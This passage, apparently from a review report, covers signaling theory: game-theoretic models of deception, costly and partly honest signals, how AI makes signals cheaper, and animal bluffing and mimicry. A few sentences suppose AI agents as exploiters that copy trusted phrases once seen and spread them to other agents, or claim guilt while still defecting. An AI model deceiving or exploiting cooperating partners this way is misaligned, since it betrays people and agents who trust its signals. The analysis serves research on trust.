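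2. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it knows the other agent's preferences and can make it expect any action.
3. If there is no deception, each agent sees the other's preferences, and each does what is best by its own preferences given what the other does.
4. Types of agent that earn more, after paying for their sophistication, become more common.

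They prove that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the highest total payoff, can be stable. The proof uses a version of the secret handshake in which preferences serve as signals. If a population plays inefficiently, a new type will outperform it by cooperating with its own kind and treating everyone else as the existing agents do.

Besides efficiency, stability requires that the gain from deviating be no larger than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. They calculate this by dividing the cost of each higher level by its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level, and taking the smallest result. These conditions are also sufficient in games where agents can punish a partner by holding its payoff below the efficient one, as they can by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

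In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a cooperator that deviates gains 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose only one higher level is worth considering, and it lowers the payoff by 0.5. Among cooperators at the lowest level, who earn 3 each, a deceiver earns 5 if its deception works and at most 3 if it fails, minus 0.5 either way.

| Chance that deception works | Effective cost of deception | A deceiver earns at most | Mutual cooperation |
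|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.9 | stable |
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.0 | just stable |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.5 | not stable |

In the stag hunt, an agent gains nothing by hunting hare when its partner hunts stag, so mutual cooperation is stable no matter how easy and reliable deception becomes.

When mutual cooperation is stable, every agent is at the lowest level of sophistication. The cooperators are easy to fool, but they are safe because lying reduces an agent's payoff by more than it adds. An advance that shrinks this reduction or makes deception more reliable can therefore end cooperation, even if all agents have access to it. If the effective cost of deception falls below the gain, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population might then cycle between naive cooperation and periods in which agents of different sophistication coexist and cooperate less.

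In the model, agents that are better at deceiving others are also harder to deceive. This link can protect cooperation in an extension where agents' preferences can depend on their partner's type. A population can then be stable with everyone at the same higher level of this ability, as long as reaching that level doesn't lower an agent's payoff too much and deceiving agents at that level requires giving up enough payoff. With the payoffs used here, reaching the level must lower an agent's payoff by less than 2, the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

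In another extension, agents that have not been deceived sometimes fail to see their partner's type. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is then never stable, whatever the cost of deception. The condition on the cost of deception therefore applies only when agents always recognize each other's type unless deceived. Few real agents are likely to meet that standard, so the theorem is better evidence about the effect of lowering that cost than about where the limit lies.

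### Signals that wear out

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulates competition among many signals, using the same payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt as this report. The main simulations have 1,800 agents and 100 signals. Each signal has a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5, the same for every sender, so the cost does not make lying harder for exploiters than honesty is for cooperators. Each agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a list of the signals it responds to by cooperating. In each generation, it plays one round with a random partner.

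In the stag hunt, cooperation became almost universal, and the agents settled on a few signals that took little to send. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but remained less common than defection. Usually one agent cooperated while the other defected. Mutual defection was also common, and mutual cooperation was fairly rare.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents kept changing signals. A signal spread while it brought its senders cooperation, even if sending it reduced their payoff, and lost its value as more agents began to defect against those who sent it. An earlier model by Salahshour, in *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* (2019), shows how cooperation comes back. When a signal is rare, agents hardly ever encounter it, so those that would cooperate with its senders lose very little. These agents can become more common, and sending the signal then becomes advantageous.

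Abolhasani and colleagues checked this explanation with a simplified model that tracks only how common each signal is and how often agents cooperate with its senders. If x is the average rate of cooperation, an agent that cooperates earns 1 + x less than one that defects, so cooperation dies out. When they added a bonus of up to 1.4 for cooperating with senders of rare signals, partial cooperation returned. The full bonus exceeds the loss when x is below about 0.4. This result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they chose the size of the bonus instead of deriving it from the simulation.

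These results only weakly support the view that signaling favors cooperators. Average payoffs rise, but in the most common kind of encounter the defector gets the whole gain, and the cooperator does worse than if everyone defected. The agents also can't be divided into cooperators and exploiters, since the same agent may cooperate with senders of one signal and defect against senders of another. Cooperation was higher when agents interacted only with their neighbors on a grid, where groups that respond to a signal in the same way can hold together longer.

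Neighbors matter even more in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Agents in this model can send one free signal or stay silent, and then decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help their partner. Usually an agent imitates a more successful neighbor, but sometimes it switches to a random strategy. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed without these random switches and barely rose with them. Cooperation survived when agents had about four neighbors each, and was highest when about one update in a thousand was random. With fewer random changes, the population stayed stuck in defection for long periods, and with many more, groups of cooperators broke up before they could grow.

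The cycle in this model differs from Robson's. Agents that signal and cooperate only with other signalers first displace the silent defectors. Agents that signal and cooperate with everyone then replace them, because the reasoning needed to treat partners differently lowers fitness. Silent agents that defect against signalers exploit these unconditional cooperators, and then silent defectors take over again. Cooperation collapses because cooperators stop checking whether their partners signal, so exploiters do not have to copy the signal.

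Song and colleagues also apply the reasoning cost to agents that signal and then defect, which builds in a disadvantage for liars. That assumption may fit people who find lying tiring, but a program can always send the same greeting and then defect without any extra reasoning. Their example of the full cycle also uses a very mild dilemma, in which help is worth 51 times its cost. Random switching brought less benefit when helping had a higher cost relative to what it gave, or when the reasoning cost was high.

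### How fast exploiters copy

In most of these models, agents discover mimicry by accident. In the simulations by Abolhasani and colleagues, about two of the 1,800 agents per generation change which signals they tend to send. Each change favors one signal picked at random from the 100, and an agent that never sent that signal before will then send it only one time in six. An agent that already sends a trusted signal can also become a mimic if a random change makes it stop cooperating with others that send it.

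But once a successful mimic exists, it multiplies quickly. An agent that earns 5 in a generation has, on average, about seven times as many offspring as one that earns 3. The temporary cooperation in these models therefore depends mainly on how long the first mimics take to appear.

An AI exploiter that can read messages could copy a trusted phrase after seeing it once, rather than acquiring it by accident, and its owner could pass the phrase on to thousands of other agents. Cooperators could also invent new signals faster, and in Traulsen and Nowak's formula, making both u and v ten times larger changes nothing. But a mimic only has to observe a signal that works, while cooperators replacing that signal have to agree on a new one without exploiters finding out.

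## Costly-signal theory: what makes faking unprofitable

If exploiters can copy any signal after seeing it once, cooperators need a costly signal, one that exploiters would lose more by faking than they would gain. Economists and biologists arrived at this idea separately in the 1970s, and biologists have disagreed ever since about who has to bear the cost.

### From job markets to handicaps

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) applied the idea to education. Suppose a less able worker produces 1 for an employer and a more able worker produces 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less able worker 1 and the more able worker 1/2, perhaps because the less able worker finds studying harder. Schooling doesn't change what either produces. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

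The higher wage adds 1 to a worker's pay but requires an amount of schooling y, which costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2. The less able worker stays out of school if y is above 1, and the more able worker goes if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore gives a separating equilibrium, a stable state in which different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type.

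This shows that a signal can be honest when lying costs more than it gains, but not that anyone is better off. With the requirement just above 1, a more able worker ends up with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If nobody went to school, employers would pay everyone the average product, which is more than 1.5 when over half of the workers are more able. In that case, schooling leaves even the more able workers worse off.

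Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, suggested that females prefer males with traits that reduce survival, such as a peacock's train, because only a high-quality male can survive with such a handicap. He made this argument verbally, without a model. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes how Zahavi came to argue that all honest signals must be costly, and that they are honest because they are wasteful. In 1977 he also proposed a different idea, that males adjust their displays to what their condition allows them to bear.

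Alan Grafen modeled the idea mathematically in 1990. In his models, a bigger display reduces a weak male's fitness more than a strong male's, so each male does best with a display that matches his quality. Grafen concluded that Zahavi was right, and most biologists accepted this. Penn and Számadó argue that the models support only the 1977 proposal, because the males in the models display as efficiently as they can and waste plays no part in keeping them honest.

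John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, which takes its name from a story about a wounded soldier who gives his water to another, is simpler. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The parent can keep a resource or give it to the child. In the version described by Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, going without the resource costs a needy child a and a healthy child b. Giving it up costs the parent d, and signaling costs the child c. Because the two are related, each counts a fraction k of the other's payoff as its own. Honest signaling is stable if

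a ≥ c + kd ≥ b

The middle term is the cost of the signal plus the child's share in the parent's loss, which is what a child loses by signaling and getting the resource. This loss should be worth accepting for a needy child but not for a healthy one.

Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5. The parent wants to feed a needy child, since 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 is more than 0.3, but not a healthy one, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 is less. The healthy child would still gain 0.25 from being fed, because the food is worth 0.4 to it and the parent's loss reduces its payoff by 0.15. The needy child would gain 0.75, so the signal is honest if c is between 0.25 and 0.75.

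In Spence's example, the two types gain the same amount from convincing the employer but face different costs. Here both children face the same cost, but the needy child gains more. Either difference can separate the types. Maynard Smith's result also seemed to confirm the handicap principle, because full honesty between parties with conflicting interests in this game requires the honest child to bear a substantial cost.

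### Who has to pay

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals have to be costly only in particular games. If signaling any quality up to one's true quality is free and signaling a higher quality is fatal, everyone signals honestly at no cost. The paper also proves that less drastic costs can have almost the same effect. Even in Grafen's model, the cost of honest signals can be arbitrarily small, provided it rises steeply enough for signals just above the honest level.

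Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, found a general formula. Let B(z) be a signaler's benefit from receiving an amount z, and let ẑ be the amount the receiver wants to give a signaler of quality q. The signal also changes the signaler's payoff by some amount T. Honesty is stable if T has the form

T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε above 0

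The second term removes the incentive to ask for slightly more than ẑ. The third ensures that small departures from ẑ in either direction reduce the signaler's payoff. The first term, D(q), is the signal's effect, positive or negative, on an honest signaler's payoff. It doesn't affect whether lying increases the payoff, so an honest signal may be costly, free or even beneficial. When T multiplies the benefit instead of adding to it, the three terms depend on each other, but honest signals can still be free or beneficial.

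Számadó and colleagues trace the opposite conclusion, that honest signals must be costly, to two extra assumptions in models like Grafen's. These models assume that stronger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality signalers send no signal and incur no cost. Together, these assumptions rule out cost-free honest signals from the start.

In the contractor and client example from the section on cheap talk, suppose the contractor wants 0.1 more than the project's need, t, but now pays a fee of 0.2 for every unit of budget it requests. Asking for slightly more than t would bring it closer to the budget it wants, but the fee cancels that gain, so it requests t. A fee of 0.2 on each unit requested beyond t would work just as well, if someone could find out what t was.

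| Arrangement | Client's average loss | Contractor's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Free messages, "small" or "large" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Exact figure, fee on the whole request | 0 | 0.110 |
| Exact figure, charge on exaggeration only | 0 | 0.010 |

Both payments make the contractor honest. The fee on the whole request leaves it worse off than if it could not communicate, while the charge on exaggeration takes nothing from an honest contractor. The fee has to be this high because it does not depend on what the project needs. Similarly, the prediction that honest begging by chicks has a single, costly form holds only if the cost of begging does not depend on the chick's condition (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019, *One problem, too many solutions*).

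Whether the cost can fall on liars alone depends largely on whether receivers can check the message. Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock's train with the dark throat patches by which male sparrows show their fighting ability. A female cannot check a peacock's genetic quality before mating, so the train has to be costly to grow. But a sparrow can test a rival's patch by starting a fight, so the patch can be easy to produce. Lachmann and colleagues predict costly signals only where interests conflict and receivers cannot verify the claim.

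A receiver that misreads an honest signal will punish the wrong sender. But punishment has an advantage that matters for AI, because senders cannot reduce the penalty themselves. Senders benefit from finding easier ways to produce a signal, and over time their discoveries can remove the production cost that kept it honest. Receivers, however, control the penalty and have little reason to reduce it.

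These results describe when honesty is stable, but Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that a population may never reach stable honesty. It could instead settle on signals that are only partly honest.

### Cheap signals that are partly honest

In the Sir Philip Sidney game above, a signal that costs 0.1 is too cheap to stop a healthy child from begging. It can still carry some information if parents do not always respond. Suppose a quarter of the children are needy. The game then has a hybrid equilibrium, in which some senders of the signal are honest and some are not, and receivers respond only part of the time:

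1. All needy children signal, and so do half of the healthy ones. A child that signals is therefore needy 40% of the time.
2. At 40%, feeding a signaling child is worth 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.3 to the parent, exactly what it costs. The parent is indifferent, and feeds 40% of the children that signal.
3. A healthy child gains 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 if the parent feeds it. At 40% this averages 0.1, exactly the cost of the signal, so healthy children have no reason to signal more or less often than they do.
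4. A needy child gains 0.75 if the parent feeds it. This averages 0.3, or 0.2 after paying for the signal.

Lowering the signal's cost does not change the mimicry rate of one half, which depends on the parent's stakes, but it does make parents respond less often. If the cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05, they feed only 20% of the children that signal, and a needy child's net gain drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

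Kane and Zollman used simulations to test which kind of signaling is likely to evolve. For each kind of equilibrium, they drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs and started 1,000 random populations per set. In almost half of the games where full honesty was possible, hardly any populations reached it. The hybrid equilibrium evolved much more often, even when children could choose between a costly signal that would support full honesty and a less costly one that would not. The hybrid did best when the signal's cost was fairly low. When the cost was close to zero, parents at the hybrid equilibrium hardly ever responded, and populations had trouble reaching it.

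*Some dynamics of signaling games* describes the same pattern in Spence's job market. If schooling costs too little to separate high-ability workers from low-ability ones, a hybrid equilibrium exists, and populations that start near it spiral toward it or circle around it. But a state in which nobody signals and employers ignore signals is stable whatever schooling costs. Theory therefore does not guarantee that a useful signal will come into use, even when its cost is right.

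### Signals of cooperative intent

In Spence's model, the signal costs able workers less than it costs less able ones, and in Maynard Smith's, needy children gain more from signaling than healthy ones do. A cooperator may have neither advantage over an exploiter. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, winning a cooperator's trust adds 2 to another cooperator's payoff but 4 to an exploiter's. If the signal costs both the same, any cost high enough to deter the exploiter would also deter the cooperator.

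A hybrid equilibrium does not make signaling worthwhile for cooperators if the signal costs both types the same amount, C. Exploiters gain 4 when trusted, so they break even if listeners trust signalers with probability C/4. Cooperators gain only 2 when trusted, so their expected gain is 2 × C/4, or half the signal's cost. In a single round, the signal therefore has to cost exploiters more than 4 and cooperators less than 2.

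This changes if the partners may meet again. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability w, and that a cooperator stops cooperating with anyone who has betrayed it. Two cooperators each gain 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w), while an exploiter still gains 4 once and nothing afterwards. Trust is therefore worth more to the cooperator than to the exploiter if w is above one half. At w = 0.8 it is worth 10 to the cooperator, so a signal that costs between 4 and 10 is worth sending only for the cooperator. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) describes this as a second way for a signal to work, in which the signal costs both types the same but shows which of them expects to benefit more from a continuing relationship.

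The calculation assumes, among other things, that exploiters defect in the first round. An exploiter that cooperates once and then defects gains 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, so a cost of 5 would not deter it, and waiting longer brings its gain closer to 10. Waiting increases the gain of any agent that puts the chance of another round above one half. The cost therefore screens out agents that defect by habit or plan to leave soon, but not a patient exploiter that cooperates until the stakes are high.

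It also assumes that an agent has to send a new costly signal to each partner. If one signal convinces everybody, as a certificate might, an exploiter could send it once and betray a new partner in every round. At w = 0.8 this would bring in 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20, twice what a cooperator gains. Preventing this requires news of a betrayal to reach the next partner.

The third assumption is that the agent knows its partner is a cooperator before it signals. If it has to signal before knowing this, and only a share q of partners are cooperators, the signal's cost has to be between 4q and 10q. The table compares the least costly such signal with no signal, where cooperators trust everyone and drop whoever betrays them. As before, a cooperator loses 1 when betrayed.

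| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's gain per partner, trusting everyone | Cooperator's gain per partner, with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 3.00 |

The signal takes away everything exploiters would gain from universal trust, which is 4q per partner. But if cooperators make up more than a fifth of agents, they are also better off without the signal, for the same reason that schooling can make able workers poorer. The signal is more useful when betrayal does more damage. If a betrayed cooperator loses 10 instead of 1, the signal benefits cooperators until they make up 71% of the population.

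A deposit avoids this expense, because only exploiters lose it. Suppose each agent hands 4 or slightly more to a third party, which returns the money unless the agent defects against a partner that cooperated. Exploiters then gain nothing, even in a single round. With a deposit of more than 2, an agent that wants the highest payoff would cooperate once trusted, so the deposit also works as a commitment. The third party must be able to tell who defected. If deposits are 4 and it wrongly keeps 5% of those made by cooperators, each cooperator loses 0.2 on average, a tenth of what it gains from trust.

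Sometimes the cooperative act is itself the signal. In the model of Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, members of a group can do something that benefits everyone else, such as sharing food or defending the group. This costs a high-quality member c and a low-quality member c′. The others then choose allies from among those who did it, and each alliance is worth s to the chosen member. If a share p of members are of high quality and only they signal, each receives s/p on average, so honest signaling is stable if

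c < s/p < c′

With s = 1, c = 2 and c′ = 5, high-quality members must make up between 20% and 50% of the group. If they are more common, each attracts too few allies to cover the cost. If they are rarer, signaling attracts so many allies that low-quality members signal too. As in the later work by Számadó and colleagues, the cost to honest signalers can be zero or negative.

The model explains why individuals might help a group without expecting repayment: helping can signal quality, meaning a hard-to-observe trait, such as skill or strength, that makes someone a valuable ally. This supports trust only in a limited sense, because a highly capable exploiter can provide a public benefit at as low a cost as a highly capable cooperator. Gintis and colleagues also consider a case in which costs are equal but benefits differ, which is closer to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The signal doesn't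 have to help the group, either. In the model, even an act that harms the group can raise average payoffs if it leads to enough alliances with high-quality members.

Robert Frank proposed a more direct sign of intent in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987). He argued that people who feel guilty about cheating will be honest even when cheating would benefit them, and that they can gain from this if others can see that they have a conscience. Blushing and other signs of emotion are hard to produce or suppress at will, so they let honest people find each other. These signs are close to an index, a signal that nobody can fake because it is physically or logically tied to what it indicates, but they are less reliable because some people can fake them.

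Even perfect signs would not eliminate exploiters if reading them takes effort. Suppose that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma a cooperator can give up 0.2 of its payoff to learn whether its partner is an exploiter. Checking saves it 1 whenever the partner is one, so it is worthwhile only if exploiters make up more than 20% of the population. Exploiters do well below that share because cooperators stop checking, and badly above it because cooperators check, unless cooperators have become very rare. The population therefore settles at about 20% exploiters. For AI agents, the harder problem is finding a reliable sign, because a program can write that it feels guilty even if nothing in it makes it less likely to defect.

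### When AI makes signals cheaper

Many human signals depend on effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use a sincere apology as an example. Writing one takes time, which suggests that the writer values the relationship, and getting the details right requires understanding the harm. A language model can supply both the length and the details. They argue that if AI reduces everyone's effort to the same level, a signal that relied on unequal effort stops working. If AI halves everyone's effort, the signal can still support trust, but only where liars have less to gain.

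Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) give a numerical example in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*. A professor recommends students, half of whom are strong and half typical. A weak letter is free and a strong letter costs the professor 4. The professor gets 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

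A cost of 4 is too low for full honesty, since getting a typical student hired is worth 6 to the professor. In the hybrid equilibrium, the professor writes strong letters for all strong students and half of the typical ones, and the employer hires two thirds of the students with strong letters. The professor's average payoff is ½ × (10 × 2/3 − 4) = 4/3. If AI lowers the cost of a strong letter to 1, the professor still writes them for half of the typical students, but the employer hires only one in six students with strong letters, so the professor's average payoff drops to 1/3. The professor would be better off promising not to use AI, but cannot make that promise credible.

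With the same payoffs, a letter that cost just over 6 would be fully honest and give the professor an average payoff of 2. Lowering the cost of letters therefore helps until it reaches 6, and hurts below that. The same is true of signals of cooperative intent. The next table uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma with w = 0.8. The listener is a cooperator that would trust nobody without a signal, because only 5% of agents are cooperators.

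| Cost of the signal | How often the listener trusts a signaler | Cooperator's gain from signaling | Exploiter's gain from signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | always | 2 | none, so it stays silent |
| just over 4 | always | 6 | none, so it stays silent |
| 2 | half the time | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | one time in ten | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | never | 0 | 0 |

At costs of 2 and 0.4, about 53% of exploiters copy the signal, but they gain nothing on average because it costs them as much as it brings in. The signal still helps cooperators more than exploiters, though their advantage disappears as the cost falls. At zero cost, the result is babbling, where the signal carries no information. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) predicts the same for job applications that anyone can tailor for free.

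In these examples the sender either signals or does not. If senders can produce more of a signal, listeners may respond to lower costs by asking for more. Suppose an employer's recognition is worth 6 to any applicant, and each unit of quality in an application costs a strong applicant 2 and a weak one 3. To stand out, the strong applicant has to submit just over two units, at a cost of 4, because a weak applicant would spend more than 6 to match that. If AI halves both unit costs, the standard rises to four units and the strong applicant still spends 4. But if AI helps weak applicants more, so that the unit costs fall to 0.8 for the strong applicant and 1 for the weak one, the standard rises to six units and the strong applicant spends 4.8. Honest signalers' total cost depends on the ratio of the two unit costs, so it can rise even when AI lowers both.

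*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Employers can still learn every worker's ability, because the wage rises with output by exactly what the extra output costs to buy, so buyers neither gain nor lose by claiming to be better than they are. The model also has equilibria in which less able workers all submit the same output. Where employers do learn everyone's ability, the purchases raise the standard for the best workers, who buy nothing and work harder than they did before AI unless AI is very cheap. If the work has no value in itself, as with a student essay, no worker gains from access to AI and many lose. Paying only for output that a watermark shows to be the worker's own has mixed effects, which depend partly on whether workers can sell output elsewhere.

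Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, adds the companies that sell the assistance and evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. In this model, AI helps weaker applicants more, so the work needed to stand out can increase enough to cancel the savings, even when employers still learn who is able. An AI company can profit from this because improving its tool for weaker applicants makes stronger ones buy more.

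Supervised trials give stronger applicants a larger cost advantage than written applications do, so stronger applicants use trials first and rely on AI-assisted work only if employers cannot offer long enough trials. All applicants can end up looking the same only when trials are already as long as employers can make them. Longer trials usually make this less likely, but they can also lead the AI company to stop serving stronger applicants and start helping weaker ones imitate them, which leaves employers knowing less about who is stronger. Once trials are long enough to deter imitation on their own, stronger applicants no longer need to buy AI output to prove their ability.

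## Observations and experiments on animals

Many animals use signals to settle fights, find mates or get food. Biologists can alter these signals and watch what happens to learn what keeps the signals reliable and how much faking persists. But most of the well-studied signals show strength, and only a few show willingness to cooperate.

*Why not lie*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment with blue jays that comes close to a direct test of the theory. One jay signaled and another responded, and the experimenters varied the cost of the signal and whether the two birds' interests agreed. When interests agreed, signalers were honest regardless of the signal's cost. When interests conflicted, signalers deceived their partners if the cost was low, and did so much less if it was high. Both results fit the theory, but the experimenters fixed the cost, so the birds could not find a lower-cost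 way to send the same signal.

### Rivals that test a claim

Lachmann and colleagues predicted that a signal can be both easy to produce and honest if receivers can check it. Paper wasps are the best-known case. Queens have black marks on a yellow face, and those with more broken, wavy marks tend to be better fighters. The marks are not obviously hard to produce, so a weak wasp would seem to gain by having a strong wasp's face.

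In *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, Tibbetts and Dale (2004) used model-airplane paint to make some wasps' facial marks more or less broken, as Milius reported in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*. Wasps with altered marks received more aggression than wasps whose paint left the pattern unchanged, and their fights lasted unusually long.

Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested whether wasps detect false signals by comparing a rival's face with how she acts. In 81 trials, a treated queen met an untreated stranger for two hours. Some queens received paint that made them look stronger, some a hormone treatment that makes wasps more dominant, and some both.

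| What the treatment changed | Aggression from the rival | Ranking between the two wasps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Usually settled and stable |
| Face only | Higher | More likely to reverse |
| Behavior only | Low | More often still unsettled at the end |
| Face and behavior | Low | Usually settled and stable |

Wasps were punished only when their faces did not match their behavior. This helps to explain why wasps punish liars even though fighting is risky and a wasp gains nothing from making others more honest. A rival that looks strong but acts weak is worth fighting because the challenger may win a higher rank. Tibbetts and Izzo add that wasps rely on the face alone in short contests over something of little value, so a false face can still work there.

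In the last row of the table, a wasp with a false face escaped punishment if her behavior matched it. The match partly reflected real ability, because the hormone helps wasps win. In an earlier experiment, treated queens dominated their rivals in 70% of trials. An exploiter that behaves well at first also matches its signal, but this does not make it a cooperator.

The wasp's signal may also work only in some places. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues compared six populations in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* (2011) and noted that many queens in Spain and Italy have plain yellow faces. Wasps with more broken marks tended to be larger in New York and Italy, but not in Hungary or in Michigan, where Tibbetts and Izzo had collected their wasps.

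A similar experiment used a cichlid fish that lives in groups, in which up to 25 helpers assist a breeding pair. In *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal in cooperative fish*, Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017) first staged fights between 20 matched pairs. By the end, winners had a dark facial stripe, while losers' stripes had turned pale. The change takes seconds and little effort. The researchers then darkened or lightened the stripes of other fish and showed each fish its reflection. Fish attacked a darkened reflection 2.6 times as often as an unaltered one, and a lightened reflection 1.5 times as often.

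Bachmann and colleagues conclude that fish punish unreliable signals in both directions, but the mirror gives some reason for caution. Although it matches the opponent to the test fish in size and strength, the reflection also copies every attack, so a dark stripe on it is not clearly a false signal. The altered stripes were also darker or paler than any in the control group, and fish may simply attack faces that look strange. The attacks landed on glass, so no fish in the test suffered for its false stripe.

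Punishment also has to be severe enough to eliminate lying. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, built a computer model inspired by the wasps. It has 3,000 agents with three levels of strength, and 85% of them start as liars. The winner of a fight benefits from punishing liars because it takes more from a defeated liar than from an honest loser. Severe penalties eventually eliminated lying, but under milder ones it persisted, at rates that differed between strong and weak agents.

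### Bluffs that survive

Some animals regularly bluff with success. Mantis shrimps threaten rivals by spreading the front limbs they strike with. Steger and Caldwell reported in 1983 that a newly molted shrimp often makes this threat even though it is too soft to strike safely. According to the University of Rochester, the biologist Eldridge Adams later watched hundreds of confrontations between mantis shrimps. He and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons proved that bluffing can persist in a stable signaling system. In their model, the strongest and the weakest animals threaten, while those in between do not. The weakest take the risk because they have the most to lose in a fight.

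Fiddler crabs bluff for much longer. A male has one huge claw. According to *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success* (Reaney and colleagues, 2008), it can make up 40% of his body mass. If he loses it, he grows another of about the same length but with less muscle, and other crabs cannot see the difference. Backwell and colleagues showed in 2000 that males with regrown claws can deter rivals with original ones, and that a regrown claw never develops into the sturdier kind. In some populations, between 10% and 45% of crabs have regrown claws, according to *Building a dishonest signal*.

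Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits in the fiddler crab*, measured males' grip strength. Among males of the same body size, a longer original claw meant a stronger grip, but a longer regrown claw did not, so a long regrown claw can hide a weak grip. The researchers also recorded which males won fights over burrows.

| Burrow owner's claw | Challenger's claw | Fights the owner won |
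|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Crabs with regrown claws did no worse than other crabs as challengers, but they lost more often as owners. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest that this is because a challenger chooses whom to fight and so can avoid having its bluff tested, whereas an owner has to face whoever arrives.

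Muramatsu and Koga (2016) filmed 138 crab fights in Japan for *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*. Males with regrown claws tended to fight smaller opponents and gave up when a fight escalated. They won 41.7% of their fights against males with original claws. Males with original claws often kept fighting opponents that looked stronger, and one drove out a burrow owner whose regrown claw was 42.7% longer than his own. Of the 139 males, 29 had regrown claws, so a rival's claw was original about four times in five. That makes claw size reliable enough to be worth heeding, though a crab that never tested a rival's claw would give up some burrows needlessly.

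Bluffing can limit its own spread even without such tactics. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, studied a game in which two animals, each strong or weak, want the same resource and first signal their strength for free. Strong animals attack any opponent that signals strength, while weak animals retreat from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the resource is worth 4, each animal loses 1 in a fight between two weak animals, and an animal beaten by a strong one loses 5.

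| Opponent | Honest weak animal gets | Bluffing weak animal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | −5 |
| Weak and honest | 1 | 4 |
| Weak and bluffing | 0 | 1 |

If half of the animals are strong, a bluffer among honest animals averages −0.5 and an honest weak animal 0.5, so bluffing does not spread. If only 30% are strong, the first bluffers average 1.3 and honest weak animals 0.7. Bluffing then spreads until three sevenths of the weak animals do it, at which point bluffers and honest weak animals both average 0.4, less than the 0.7 weak animals averaged when all were honest. Half of all signals of strength are now false, but honest weak animals still do better to retreat from an animal that signals strength, because standing their ground would bring them −5 half of the time and 1 the other half.

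Biologists have disputed whether such mixtures would evolve. Helgesen and colleagues found none in simulations that allowed every possible strategy. Számadó allowed the same strategies and found that both honest populations and mixtures evolved readily, especially if the population began with only a few strategies. The range of payoffs also strongly affected the result.

In the game, weak animals bluff as often as it benefits them. Among the crabs, the number of bluffers also depends on how many males lose a claw, and a mantis shrimp can bluff about its soft shell only after a molt. Bluffing may therefore be rarer in these animals than it would be if it depended only on its benefits.

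### Copying another species

Mimicry between species is closer to the problem cooperators face, because the mimic exploits the victim's trust in a signal. Female Photuris fireflies imitate the flashes that females of other species use to answer males, then eat the males that approach. James Lloyd reported in 1975 that females of one Photuris species changed their answer to suit different prey, and seldom answered more than ten males without catching one. Males cannot protect themselves by ignoring answering flashes, because they must approach one to mate. When receivers benefit this much from responding to a signal, it can persist despite a good deal of mimicry.

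Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that follow other animals as they feed, give alarm calls when a predator approaches. They also give false alarms and take the food that fleeing animals drop, which provides about 23% of their diet. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) recorded 51 kinds of alarm call, most of them copied from other species. When they played the same false alarm to pied babblers three times, the birds went back to feeding sooner after the third, but not if the third call was of a different kind. Wild drongos often switch calls when they target the same victim again, and their honest alarms give victims a reason to keep listening. In the evolutionary models, a larger stock of signals helped cooperators restart cooperation after mimics had spread, but here it helps the exploiter avoid being ignored.

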